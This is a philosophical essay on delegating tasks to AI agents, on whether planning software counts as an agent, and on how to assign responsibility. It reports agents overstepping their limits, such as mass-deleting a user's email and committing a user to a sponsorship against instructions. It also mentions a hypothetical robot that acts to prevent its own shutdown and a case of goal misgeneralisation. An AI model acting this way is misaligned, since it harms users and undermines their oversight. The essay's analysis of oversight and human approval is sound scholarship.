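Stability also comes to depend on communication. If the gardener decides in mid-August to dig up the bed and lay paving, she has dropped her plan for the flowers, but the software will keep watering them until she tells it to stop. The software, in turn, shouldn't replace her end with another, as happens in drift.

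Whether these norms bind the software itself depends on whether software is the kind of thing that can reason badly. Even if it isn't, we can call its plan bad, just as we can criticise a plan in a book without blaming the book. The norms can also guide what we require of developers. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which a system must ask before high-risk steps, show how uncertain its recommendations are, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a reliable log. A woman planning her own trip to Lisbon needs none of these features because she holds all the plans herself.

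### How much of the choosing people hand over

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 functions that developers had published for agents to call between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein calls these functions "tools" and sorts them by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it or change something outside itself, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Functions for changing things rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the sixteen months. The rise came from growth in general-purpose functions, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser and so take steps that nobody listed in advance. AI helped to make 6 per cent of new packages of these functions in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

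Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages. An agent may never have called a function that was downloaded. Software-related functions made up 90 per cent of the downloads, so the figures mostly reflect what programmers do.

Stein distinguishes what agents are able to do from how much they do without direction. An agent with access to a bank account, for example, may still have to ask before every payment. Stein cites a survey of deployers in which 68 per cent restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

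Figures on use also don't show whether agents choose acceptable means. Summer Yue, a researcher with Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, and according to The Star it started deleting messages by the thousands. If the agent was deleting them to tidy her inbox, then by Yao's four questions this looks more like the Davos sponsorship than like drift.

Companies are giving agents more ways to commit their users. Lee told CBS News that agents were fully capable of shopping but that his company didn't recommend using them for it yet. According to Netzwoche's *OpenAI lanciert Bezahlfunktion für KI-Agenten* (2026), OpenAI introduced a payment function in November 2026 that lets its agents complete purchases for users. At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use it.

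### Keeping unwanted means out

In The Star, Lee suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but not letting it send any without checking first. Fortune (2026) describes a product, NanoClaw, that works this way. When the agent tries to do something sensitive, such as sending an email or deleting a file, a person receives a card in Slack or WhatsApp and approves or rejects the action. Ordinary software handles the approval, with no AI involved.

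Approving individual steps would have helped Heyneman more than approving a plan in advance. A plan written before he went to bed would probably have listed finding people, writing to them and negotiating, and he would have had no reason to object. A request for approval during the night would have shown him the sponsorship. But he was asleep, and if he had stayed awake to approve every message, he might have stopped reading them after a few dozen. Yao accepts that users may get used to such requests.

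Some users accept their agents' mistakes. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent pay his parking tickets and text his friends, told Metz that human employees make mistakes too.

A user who lists forbidden means in advance doesn't have to supervise the software as it works. In Bratman's terms, the list gives the software part of the filter that the user's other plans would have provided. In NanoClaw, an organisation sets the outer limits, and its employees can tighten but not loosen them. The prohibitions have to be fairly general, since hardly anyone would think to forbid sponsoring a conference. Even a general limit can fail to cover a case. Heyneman's agent hadn't paid anyone but had agreed that he would pay, so a spending cap on a card would not have stopped it. A ban on making commitments would have covered the case, but the software would have had to recognise a commitment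 in the middle of a long exchange of messages. If Metz is right that the agent went against its instructions, telling it the limit wasn't enough.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how independently an agent acts, whatever its capabilities. They define five levels by the role of the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the levels with an imagined user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

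As an operator, the user does the long-term planning, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports when asked. As a collaborator, she edits a plan the agent has drafted, divides the work with it and can take over any part. As a consultant, she gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over. As an approver or observer, she does even less. The model and the functions it can call are the same at every level, so a developer can't justify an agent's independence by how capable it is.

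These levels show who works out the means, and by the third the agent does most of the planning. But each level describes a whole way of working, while the trouble at Davos came from a single step. Heyneman could safely have been an observer while the agent searched the internet, but he needed to be at least an approver when it discussed money. An agent that changed levels with the stakes would have suited him better than one fixed at a single level.

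None of this determines what an agent should do when it runs out of permitted means. A developer could require the agent to fail the task rather than work around any of its limits.

The rule addresses a weakness in letting software choose the means. A person who can't find acceptable means can restore coherence by giving up the end, but software that treats its end as fixed has to keep looking, and the remaining options may get worse. Permission to fail lets the software stop. The rule would not have helped Heyneman, however, if he had never mentioned money, because the agent would have had no instruction to work around. A model that fails too readily is also of little use, since the gardener doesn't want her software to give up on the flowers because one shop has no timers. She can tell it that she would rather lose the flowers than owe anyone more than 200 dollars or take water from the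 house next door. These limits show how much the flowers matter to her, which a request to keep them alive would not.

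## Whether a tool that plans is itself an agent

When people complain that the gardener's software planned badly or chose the wrong tap, they use words that philosophers of action normally keep for people and animals. We also call a car stubborn when it won't start, but we don't mean it literally. Whether a planning tool literally "planned" or "chose" depends on what something needs in order to act.

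Davidson's test is whether someone did a thing intentionally under some description. This presupposes that the candidate can intend something, so the test doesn't settle whether a tool that plans is an agent. Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* that philosophers seldom noticed this gap because they mostly studied healthy adults, whom everybody accepts as agents. They could therefore start by asking which parts of an adult's behaviour are actions. With infants, insects and software, we first have to ask whether the thing is an agent.

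Wong describes two ways to find out whether something is an agent. The first is to work out what inside undisputed agents enables them to act, then check whether the candidate has something similar. This risks excluding anything built differently from us. The second is to watch the candidate and ask whether its behaviour makes sense only as an agent's. This counts too many things as agents, since people readily see agency even in moving geometric shapes. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence.

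### Representations, goals and acting on them

The least demanding answer comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) gives the example of believing there is a beer in the fridge. Seeing the beer typically causes this state, and the state, together with the goal of having a beer, leads someone to go to the fridge. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role has the belief, whether it is made of cells or silicon.

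Köhler takes three conditions for agency from Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to process the two together so that it acts when the world doesn't match the specification. Köhler applies these conditions to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The program has a state that changes with the position on the board. It tends to make moves that lead to victory, which is a reason to attribute to it the goal of winning. And it works out its moves from the position and the goal together.

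Köhler stresses that these conditions are easy to satisfy, which may be a weakness. The sensor in the flower bed has a reading that represents how damp the soil is and a level that specifies how damp it should be. When the two differ, the valve opens. A functionalist can reply that beliefs also interact with one another. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge can use that belief to fetch one, cross beer off a shopping list, or warn a guest who has given up drinking. The sensor's reading can only control a valve, so it resembles a belief only slightly, if at all.

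In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency without drawing a line between agents and other systems. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, and treat each agent as a point in a space with one dimension per capacity. A motion-sensitive light switch scores very low on these dimensions. A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, all without a proper nervous system. A robot vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided we remember how limited they are.

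| Capacity | Sprinkler and sensor | Neighbour | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing the surroundings, itself and its options | one moisture reading | the bed, the weather, his own week | the request, the forecast, shops' replies, its own steps so far |
| Having goals | a level the gardener chose | many, including this one | the goal in the request |
| Expecting some options to turn out better | no | yes | yes, such as a timer over a student |
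| Selecting what to do on that basis | no, one fixed response | yes | yes |
| Planning and checking progress | no | yes | yes, during the task |
| Learning from results | no | yes | during the task, and afterwards if it keeps records |
| Doing all this without outside control | only its fixed response | yes | between the request and the closing report |

The neighbour also has capacities that Chai and Railton reserve for more sophisticated agents, such as emotion and the ability to regulate himself by norms. But the AI agent is much closer to him than to the sprinkler on the seven basic capacities.

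The language model alone would score lower, because the abilities in the last column belong to the whole system of model, surrounding software and accumulated text. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes the same point about computers in general. If running a program produces an agent, the agent is the whole system and not the underlying machine, just as the voter is the person and not her brain.

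### Which outcomes the software intends

If the software is an agent, we should be able to say which results it was aiming at and which were side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

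To work through the test with numbers, suppose the gardener's software scores 100 points if the flowers live and loses a point for every dollar it spends. If it hires the student for 40 dollars, she waters the bed from the tap by the side gate, the water bill next door goes up, and the software scores 100 − 40 = 60 points. If it does nothing, the flowers die and it scores 0. We now guarantee one outcome at a time and check whether doing nothing becomes at least as good as hiring her.

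| Outcome guaranteed anyway | Value of doing nothing | At least 60? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flowers survive | 100 | yes | intended as the end |
| Water reaches the bed | 100 | yes | intended as a means |
| The bill next door goes up | 0 | no | side effect |

The full definition allows for several reasons that work only together. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, when no single reason would have been enough. So Ward and colleagues let us guarantee a set of outcomes Y, and require that

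expected value of the chosen course ≤ expected value of the alternative with Y guaranteed.

They also require that no smaller set satisfy the inequality. "Water reaches the bed and the bill goes up" satisfies it, but so does "water reaches the bed" alone, so the bill is excluded. They also restrict the guarantee to circumstances in which the agent's choice made the difference. If someone falls asleep with a video app running, the recommendation software didn't intend the extra viewing, because it would have happened whatever the software recommended.

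Means count as intended under this definition. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine, and if someone tries to switch it off before it finishes, it also intends to prevent that. So a planning tool can intend things that its user never considered. Side effects don't count as intended, even when the agent foresees them, but this alone doesn't excuse the agent. Ward and colleagues note that a separate notion, indirect intent, covers almost certain side effects. On Davidson's test, if the software intentionally hired the student, raising the bill next door was also its action, though not an intentional one.

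We can't read a language model's values directly, as we can in this example, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition based on behaviour. We arrange for the outcome to happen whatever the system does, and see whether the system changes course. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best by its own values, however the situation changes, and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so.

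They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

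Ward and colleagues then tried the method on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" and, once that worked, towards "banana". In a test without an assigned goal, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the message included the news that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that getting help to the user had been its reason for the first answer.

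In one test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. The sentence may instead have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the test went wrong because the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

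These tests are illustrations based on single exchanges, and a language model may change its answer because of an irrelevant change in wording. If giving a different output for a different input were enough to pass, the sprinkler would pass too, since its valve stays shut after rain. But the definition requires a change of policy, meaning the whole rule that links inputs to outputs, and the sprinkler's rule never changes. Ward and colleagues admit, however, that it is unclear what counts as a language model's policy. Their method is therefore better for identifying an agent's reasons than for determining whether something is an agent.

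The gardener could tell the software that heavy rain is certain every other night and see whether it drops its plan to hire the student. If it hires the student anyway, it had some other reason, or it failed to connect the rain with the plan.

### Not working against itself

A system could pass such tests one at a time and still undo with one output what it had achieved with another. Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that an agent also needs ways of preventing this. For example, a guest at a buffet wants both to eat and to keep her friends' good opinion. If she weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, she might achieve neither, even if she were good at pursuing each.

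Shea thinks this coherence requirement is easy to overlook because it is implicit in some theories. If having a goal is just showing a certain pattern of behaviour, a system whose outputs cancelled out would show no such pattern and so would have no goal. But if goals are real states inside a system, it could have many goals and still defeat itself. This risk increases as the system gets better at pursuing goals. Since people are often inconsistent too, Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree.

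During a single task, the gardener's software has some protection against conflicting actions, because each step adds to a text that affects the next. But suppose she has also asked it, in a separate task, to reduce her water bill. One run pays the student to water the bed, and the other tells the student to stop. Each run pursues its goal competently, but together they achieve nothing. On Shea's view, each run would then have a better claim to be an agent than the software as a whole. A developer could change this by giving the runs a shared record and a settled order of priorities.

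### Ends of its own, a living body, experience

Some philosophers think that no amount of this would be enough. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends, whereas AI agents pursue ends that people assign them. Xabier Barandiaran holds that some outcomes matter to agents because agents actively maintain themselves by interacting with their surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die if it finds none, but nothing happens to the gardener's software if the flowers die. Barandiaran therefore suggested that AI may be intelligence without agency.

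This account explains why it should matter to an agent whether it succeeds, which the functional conditions leave out. But people also act for ends that have nothing to do with staying alive. A hunger striker refuses food for a political cause, and her refusal is plainly an action. A defender could say that only living things can have ends, even if not all of those ends serve survival. That would need a separate argument, and Wong points out that we would need reasons to think that other architectures can't support agency. The requirement also might not exclude machines forever. *Generative models of living development*, a 2026 paper on artificial life, accepts that synthetic systems can show "agency-like organization", including self-maintenance. It reserves genuine agency for things with a first-person perspective and leaves open whether any artificial system could have one.

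*Moral zombies*, a paper on whether algorithms can be moral agents, also argues that agency requires experience. It claims that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull, and that programmed goals exert no such pull. But a footballer who adjusts her leg without thinking seems to feel no such pull either. The argument is more plausible for moral agency, where we expect someone to care about having done wrong. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* quotes the philosopher Kagan, who disagrees and imagines robots without consciousness that are nevertheless "full-blown agents", with plans and ambitions for their own lives. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but still call them agents.

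Anandi Hattiangadi's objection, as Facal reports it, doesn't depend on experience. She holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions because they only reproduce statistical patterns in text. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs as a by-product, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether it does is largely an empirical question. List also cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This finding doesn't show that the models have desires, but it is evidence about their internal workings as well as their outputs.

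### The start button

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that AI systems never act, however well they adapt. He imagines a factory that builds cars by itself once somebody presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a working car that differs from the design. In his view, the robots carried out a program that allowed for adapting rather than deciding to adapt, and they would have done nothing without the button. He says the same of a factory that could make anything on request, because the request would serve as the button and also supply the purpose.

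Calderonio acknowledges that people respond to triggers too, but he answers that a man woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed, whereas the factory can only finish the car or fail. He concludes that pressing the button activates a machine and doesn't delegate anything to it. In ordinary delegation the other party accepts the task, and the machine can't accept a task because it can't object to one.

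The argument therefore depends more on the ability to refuse than on the button, and software can refuse requests, as GPT-4 did with the second request for a translation. Calderonio replies that such a refusal expresses the will of the programmers who set the criteria. That is fair when somebody has written a rule, such as "reject any order over 200 dollars", but less convincing for a trained model, because nobody wrote a rule about that particular request. Training gave the model a general tendency, much as upbringing gives a child a tendency not to steal, and when the child resists temptation we don't say that the parents refused. Calderonio points out that children outgrow their parents' control, while software always needs an input. This is a real difference, but it concerns who decides whether the software starts, and a sheepdog that waits for the shepherd's whistle still herds the sheep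 itself.

The point about delegation is stronger. The neighbour agreed to look after the flowers, and software probably can't agree to anything in that sense. But the sheepdog hasn't agreed to anything either, so the lack of an agreement doesn't show that the software isn't an agent.

### The painter's robot

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, a 2025 article in Contemporary Aesthetics, Holtgrave accepts that we could describe AI systems as agents but doubts that we should when a human agent is also involved. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first it often produces something she didn't want, but she learns what to expect and how to give it more detailed instructions, until it is as familiar to her as a brush. A visitor who watches the robot at work says that the robot made the picture. Holtgrave thinks the visitor would credit the painter if he knew the robot as well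 as she does. Similarly, if someone burns his hair because he doesn't know how to use a toaster, calling the toaster an agent doesn't explain what happened. When a person and a weaker candidate for agency both contribute to a result, the weaker candidate may seem to be an agent only because of our ignorance.

Holtgrave calls the missing knowledge "practical knowledge", meaning know-how that comes from using a thing rather than what Anscombe meant by the term. Someone can have this know-how without understanding how the thing works inside, as a photographer can master a camera without understanding its physics. Nor does the know-how have to remove chance. An artist who throws dice intends a chance result, and no second agent is responsible for how the dice land.

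He is right that surprise is no evidence of agency. But his painter masters the robot partly by giving it ever more detailed orders, and so chooses the means herself. The gardener wants her software to choose them. She might come to know its habits, as she might know her neighbour's, well enough to predict that it would look for a timer first and then for a student, but the software would still choose the steps.

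Holtgrave discusses a labourer on a building site, who could be both a tool and an agent. If the construction fails, he says, it is implausible to blame the failure on the managers not knowing how to use labourers. He thinks that explanation is right for software, and sometimes it is. But the gardener's software had access to a message that identified the tap's owner, and took no account of it. Better instructions might have prevented the mistake, but that would be equally true of a labourer's mistake.

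Learning how a machine works can change whether we regard it as an agent. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* describes an observer who knows a robot's general layout. She may regard the robot as an agent if it does its own computing, but not if she learns that someone steers it by remote control, because the decisions then come from that person. According to the same paper, a developer who sees only deterministic algorithms does not regard even the robot that does its own computing as an agent.

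### Explaining behaviour by goals

If a developer's knowledge of how an AI system works were enough to show that it isn't an agent, complete knowledge of neurons would show that people aren't agents either. List replies that one system can have correct descriptions at several levels. We can describe a voter's neurons and still be right to say that she voted for a party because she preferred its policies. Likewise, describing an AI system's algorithm doesn't rule out that the system pursued a goal.

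Suppose somebody has a record of every calculation behind the software's email to the student. To understand why it wrote to her, he would still have to know that the shop had no timers and that the software was looking for another way to water the bed. Knowing this, he could tell that it would probably have written the same email if the shop had said "discontinued" instead of "out of stock", but not if the shop had offered a timer. The record doesn't make this clear. List counts a state as controlling an action if the action wouldn't have happened without that state, and would have happened with it in other similar circumstances. The goal of watering the bed can pass this test, but the exact pattern of numbers in the computer fails it because many slightly different patterns would have led to the same email.

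Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining what a system does by what it believes and wants. He held that a system is an agent if the stance is useful enough in explaining and predicting its behavior, and that there is no further fact to discover. This test also excludes the sprinkler, because once we know that a low reading opens the valve, we learn nothing more from hearing that the sprinkler wants damp soil.

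List also describes a more cautious version, in which a good explanation by goals is evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This version is better because, if the emails turned out to come from a person in an office, an explanation by goals would still work, but the goals would be that person's. There is also internal evidence that the gardener's software is an agent, since the request, the plan and the results so far all affect its next step. That makes it an agent in the functional sense, the same sense in which Köhler counts animals and young children as minimal agents.

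### A goal from somebody else

The software is keeping the flowers alive only because the gardener asked it to. Chai and Railton observe that people set most of the goals of today's AI agents and leave the agents to form subgoals and plans. The neighbour also got this goal from the gardener, but it became his own when he agreed to help. It now guides what he does, and he can weigh it against his other goals. He may drop it if his daughter falls ill, and he may be sorry if the flowers die.

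The goal can guide the software in the same way. The software can weigh the goal to some extent, since its training may lead it to refuse a harmful means or a harmful request. There is little reason to think it would be sorry. Even the guidance is uncertain. The trainers of the first CoinRun program wanted it to collect coins, but it pursued a goal nobody had given it, running to the end of the level. So the gardener can't assume that her software pursues the goal in her request, though she can test this by changing the circumstances.

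According to Facal, Jeff Sebo advised at the symposium asking which capacities matter for a given question instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. The limits on the gardener's guidance and practical knowledge are the same whether or not the software is an agent, because she can't correct or settle steps she knows nothing about. The case against counting the software as part of her mind depends only on the software having a goal that keeps guiding it after she has stopped. For Bratman's norms to apply, the software must also be able to notice and repair conflicts in its plans.

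Hart and Honoré's principle is the most demanding, because only a free act breaks the causal chain. List would call the software's choice of tap free if our best explanation presented the software as choosing between real alternatives and controlling what it did. On that account, the chain traced back from the neighbour's tap might stop at the software. If a free choice also requires the chooser to have ends of its own to weigh against the one it was given, the chain continues back to the gardener.

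## Instrument, collaborator or proxy

A police dog, a business partner and a lawyer are all agents, but we divide responsibility differently depending on which of them causes harm while serving somebody. So even if the gardener's software has some agency, we still don't know how she is related to its actions. If it is a minimal agent, which can act but can't be morally responsible for what it does, it might still be her instrument, as a working dog is. Or it might be her collaborator in a joint task, or her proxy, whose acts count as hers because she has authorised them.

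### The responsibility gap

Much of the interest in these relations comes from a problem about blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control" to take responsibility for them. He called this the responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon explain it by listing what standard theories usually require of a responsible person: she caused the outcome, intended it, had control and knew what she was doing. The makers of a machine that learns may lack the control and the knowledge, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can take the blame.

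Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose one of them kills people it should have spared. Its programmers couldn't control or predict what it would do once it had learned from its surroundings. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but her orders no longer determined its targets. The weapon acted on its own, but punishing it would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed.

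Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone can't create a responsibility gap. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, we still hold her responsible even though she couldn't predict what it would do. Anyone who believes in the gap therefore has to show that a machine's agency removes human responsibility in a way that chance doesn't. Nyholm thinks most current machines have the wrong kind of agency for this.

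### Raking leaves together

Nyholm describes increasingly demanding kinds of agency. A basic agent pursues goals based on representations. A principled agent also follows rules about how it may pursue them. A supervised agent does this under the watch of an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and respond by defending or changing them.

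A self-driving car uses data from its sensors to reach its destination, and it obeys the traffic rules. Its driver can take the wheel, or its engineers can change its software. It is therefore a supervised agent, but not a responsible one, because it can't discuss its reasons. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who can follow a parent's rules but can't yet argue about them, though the child can do far more kinds of things than the car.

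He then asks who started the activity. A child who decides to play with her toys is acting individually, even if her parents are watching. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, Nyholm says they are collaborating, even though the child does most of the work. The car is in the same position as the child with the rake, since the traveller chose the destination and designers and lawmakers chose the rules. A military robot that pursues its commanders' goals is also in this position.

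In another of Nyholm's cases, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, the adult supervises it, and only the adult is a responsible agent. We hold the adult responsible, so the child's lack of responsibility doesn't leave a gap. Nyholm applies this reasoning to two crashes in 2016. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car, the company said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. On Nyholm's view, both responses make sense, because the Tesla's driver was supposed to supervise it, while Google's own engineers monitored and updated their car. This is a little generous to Tesla, which promised to improve its sensors after the crash and so was evidently supervising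 the car's performance too.

Nyholm's case for collaboration depends on what collaborating involves. On Bratman's theory of shared activity, as Köhler sets it out, two people share an intention to do something if and only if:

- each of them intends that they do it;
- each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh, meaning that they could do it in a way that carries out both people's subplans;
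- all of this is common knowledge between them.

Two friends out for a walk meet these conditions, but two strangers who happen to walk side by side don't, even if they keep in step.

Köhler argues that a passenger and a self-driving car needn't meet Bratman's conditions for sharing an intention. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car intends to drive to a certain address. The car can do its job without either of them intending that they drive there together. Bratman's theory seems to assume partners of equal standing, so Köhler also considers Scott Shapiro's version for groups with a boss, in which the subordinate adopts the boss's orders as subplans. This doesn't help, because the boss and the subordinate must still share an intention. Other theories are even less promising for Nyholm. Margaret Gilbert, for example, holds that sharing an intention creates obligations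 between the partners, and a minimal agent can't have obligations.

Nyholm could reply that he means something looser by "collaboration". He counts the child with the rake and her father as collaborating, even though she may not intend that they clear the lawn together. But in this looser sense, the word adds little to his account of responsibility. The adult in the bank is responsible because he planned the robbery, supervised it and can answer for it, and all of this would still be true if we said he had used the child.

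Köhler doesn't rule out a system that meets Bratman's conditions, and some uses of AI agents come closer to them than a car ride does. Suppose the gardener and her software draft a watering plan together. She removes the shade cloth from the plan, and the software adjusts the watering times. When she says she will fill the water butt herself, it reminds her to do it before the hot weekend. On a functionalist view, this behaviour is some evidence that the software has the goal that they keep the bed alive together, and not only the goal that the bed survives. But the software that works alone all August gives no sign of this joint goal, since it would carry on watering as before if the gardener lost interest in the flowers.

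The arrangement also has to include a supervisor. Nyholm accepts that there could be a responsibility gap if people lost control of a robot and couldn't stop it, or if a robot appeared on a battlefield from nowhere. A gardener who has left her phone at home isn't supervising anything either, though her loss of control is less dramatic.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, agrees with Nyholm that automated cars don't act independently of people, but thinks the worry about gaps remains. Nyholm suggests working out who is most responsible for what a car does by asking who supervises its driving, who can start it, stop it or take over, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands how it works. De Jong replies that the answer to each question may be a different person.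 A car on its way to the grocery shop is working with its owner, who wants groceries, and also with its maker, who determines how it gets there. The owner and the maker have no common project, and neither takes orders from the other. If the car crashes, we know who may be to blame but not how to divide the blame between them.

Nyholm admits that such cases are difficult and doesn't try to resolve them. But a disagreement about shares of responsibility isn't a gap in Matthias's sense, since the owner and the maker can both be responsible even if we disagree about the proportions. De Jong's case is stronger where it draws on John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, which arises when people want to punish someone for a harm and nobody deserves the punishment. Suppose a car kills a cyclist because of small oversights by six suppliers, none bad enough to deserve more than a reprimand. The blame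 we can fairly assign may then be much less than the death seems to warrant. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it also occurs when a bridge collapses. According to de Jong, the car case differs in that the people involved may not even belong to the same undertaking.

### The police dog

Köhler thinks the right comparison is with animals. People ride horses, plough with cattle, and keep dogs to find drugs and cats to catch mice. These animals are minimal agents that work under supervision, and we use them as instruments. When a police dog bites a bystander, we still consider whether people are responsible, even though the dog is an agent. We ask whether the trainer prepared the dog properly and warned the police about its temper, and whether the handler knew how to control it and should have brought it into a crowd at all.

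Köhler proposes the same kinds of rules for AI. Developers must train and test a system for its intended job, give users reasonable control over it and guard against foreseeable harms. Users must learn about the risks and avoid increasing them. He also explains the bank robbery this way, since the adult was using the child as an instrument. In his view, an instrument's agency makes no difference to the responsibility of the person using it. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine each have a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, using one is no better or worse than using the other.

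This gives him an answer to Sparrow. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, whoever sends it into battle acts recklessly and is responsible for the deaths. If the robot is reliable and everyone has taken proper care, any harm it still does is an accident. We already accept that nobody is to blame for some accidents with ordinary tools.

David Gunkel has criticised the view that technology is only ever an instrument, so that a human must always answer for what it does. According to de Jong, he thinks autonomous machines, machine learning and social robots all challenge this view. A self-driving car, for instance, replaces the driver and leaves the car much as it was. The programmers of the Go program AlphaGo designed its training but couldn't foresee its moves, so it seems odd to credit them with each one. Gunkel accepts that the instrumental view works well for some technology,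 such as corkscrews and garden hoses. For the new machines, he considers applying it strictly, giving machines some moral agency of their own, or spreading responsibility across people and machines.

Gunkel's examples count against the view that an instrument contributes nothing of its own, but not against Köhler, whose instruments include horses. A sheepdog takes over work that a shepherd's boy might have done, and the shepherd can't foresee every turn it makes, but he is still using it.

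A tool that plans better than its user is a harder case than a horse. Köhler discusses chess engines, which play so well that no human can predict their moves. Someone who analyses her games with one is plainly using it, so superior planning alone doesn't turn an instrument into something else. But a chess engine can only suggest moves, while the gardener's software can hire people, spend money and make promises to strangers.

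The rules for animals work because handlers know roughly what can go wrong. A dog may bite, run off or bark all night. It is harder to foresee that an AI agent will agree to a corporate sponsorship on its user's behalf, as one did in the Davos case. The gardener wants her software to find means that she wouldn't have thought of, so she can't list in advance all the harms those means might cause. Köhler can reasonably reply that someone who can't assess a risk should limit the tool, for example with a spending cap, or leave it alone. But Köhler also thinks that users can assess the risks of AI better than those of animals, and should therefore meet stricter standards. For a gardener with an AI agent, this seems the wrong way round. She has known dogs all her life, but only the developers have watched the software attempt thousands of tasks, so they should bear more of the duty to look for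 hidden risks.

A better planner also changes what careful use involves. A dog handler shows care by keeping close control. But if there is good reason for the software to water at six in the morning, the gardener makes the watering worse by switching it to noon because that feels right. Sometimes careful use means leaving the tool alone, and then she has little to do except choose a good tool, set its limits and check the results.

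Köhler's account is weakest when everyone has done all this and the tool still does something wrong. He would call it an accident. When a well-trained dog bites a stranger, the owner gains nothing. But if the gardener's software takes water from the house next door, it does so as a means to her end, and she keeps the flowers the water saved. Even if nobody is to blame, someone still has to pay for the water, and calling it an accident doesn't settle who.

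### Power of attorney

When a company's lawyers file the right papers, the company has filed for bankruptcy, even if nobody else at the company took part in the filing. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) explains how an act by one agent, the proxy, can count as the act of another, the principal.

Ludwig begins with things that can serve their function only because people accept them as serving it. A piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill, and a piece of wood is the king in a game of chess, because the people involved treat them that way. A spokesperson's role is similar. A group appoints her and gives her a message, she accepts the role, and her audience recognises her as speaking for the group. When she delivers the message in that role, the group makes an announcement, which it would not have done if she had said the same words to a friend over dinner.

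A proxy can also make choices. Suppose a woman gives someone power of attorney over her investments and tells him to use his judgement. Ludwig says that she counts as buying whatever shares he buys for her. She intentionally handles her investments through him, but she doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares and needn't know she has bought them. This example fits a planning tool best. If the software's orders count as the gardener's, she has bought a tap timer in this sense, without choosing it or knowing about it.

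The proxy model covers a limited range of cases. Ludwig notes that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it, just as you can't shoot a man by persuading someone else to. Proxies perform acts that matter because of their social standing, such as buying, hiring and announcing. Software might buy a timer as the gardener's proxy, but she can't hold a hose by proxy. Ludwig also excludes people who act in someone's name without that person's authority. If a court-appointed guardian buys bonds with a child's money, the guardian acts for the child, but we don't say that the child bought the bonds.

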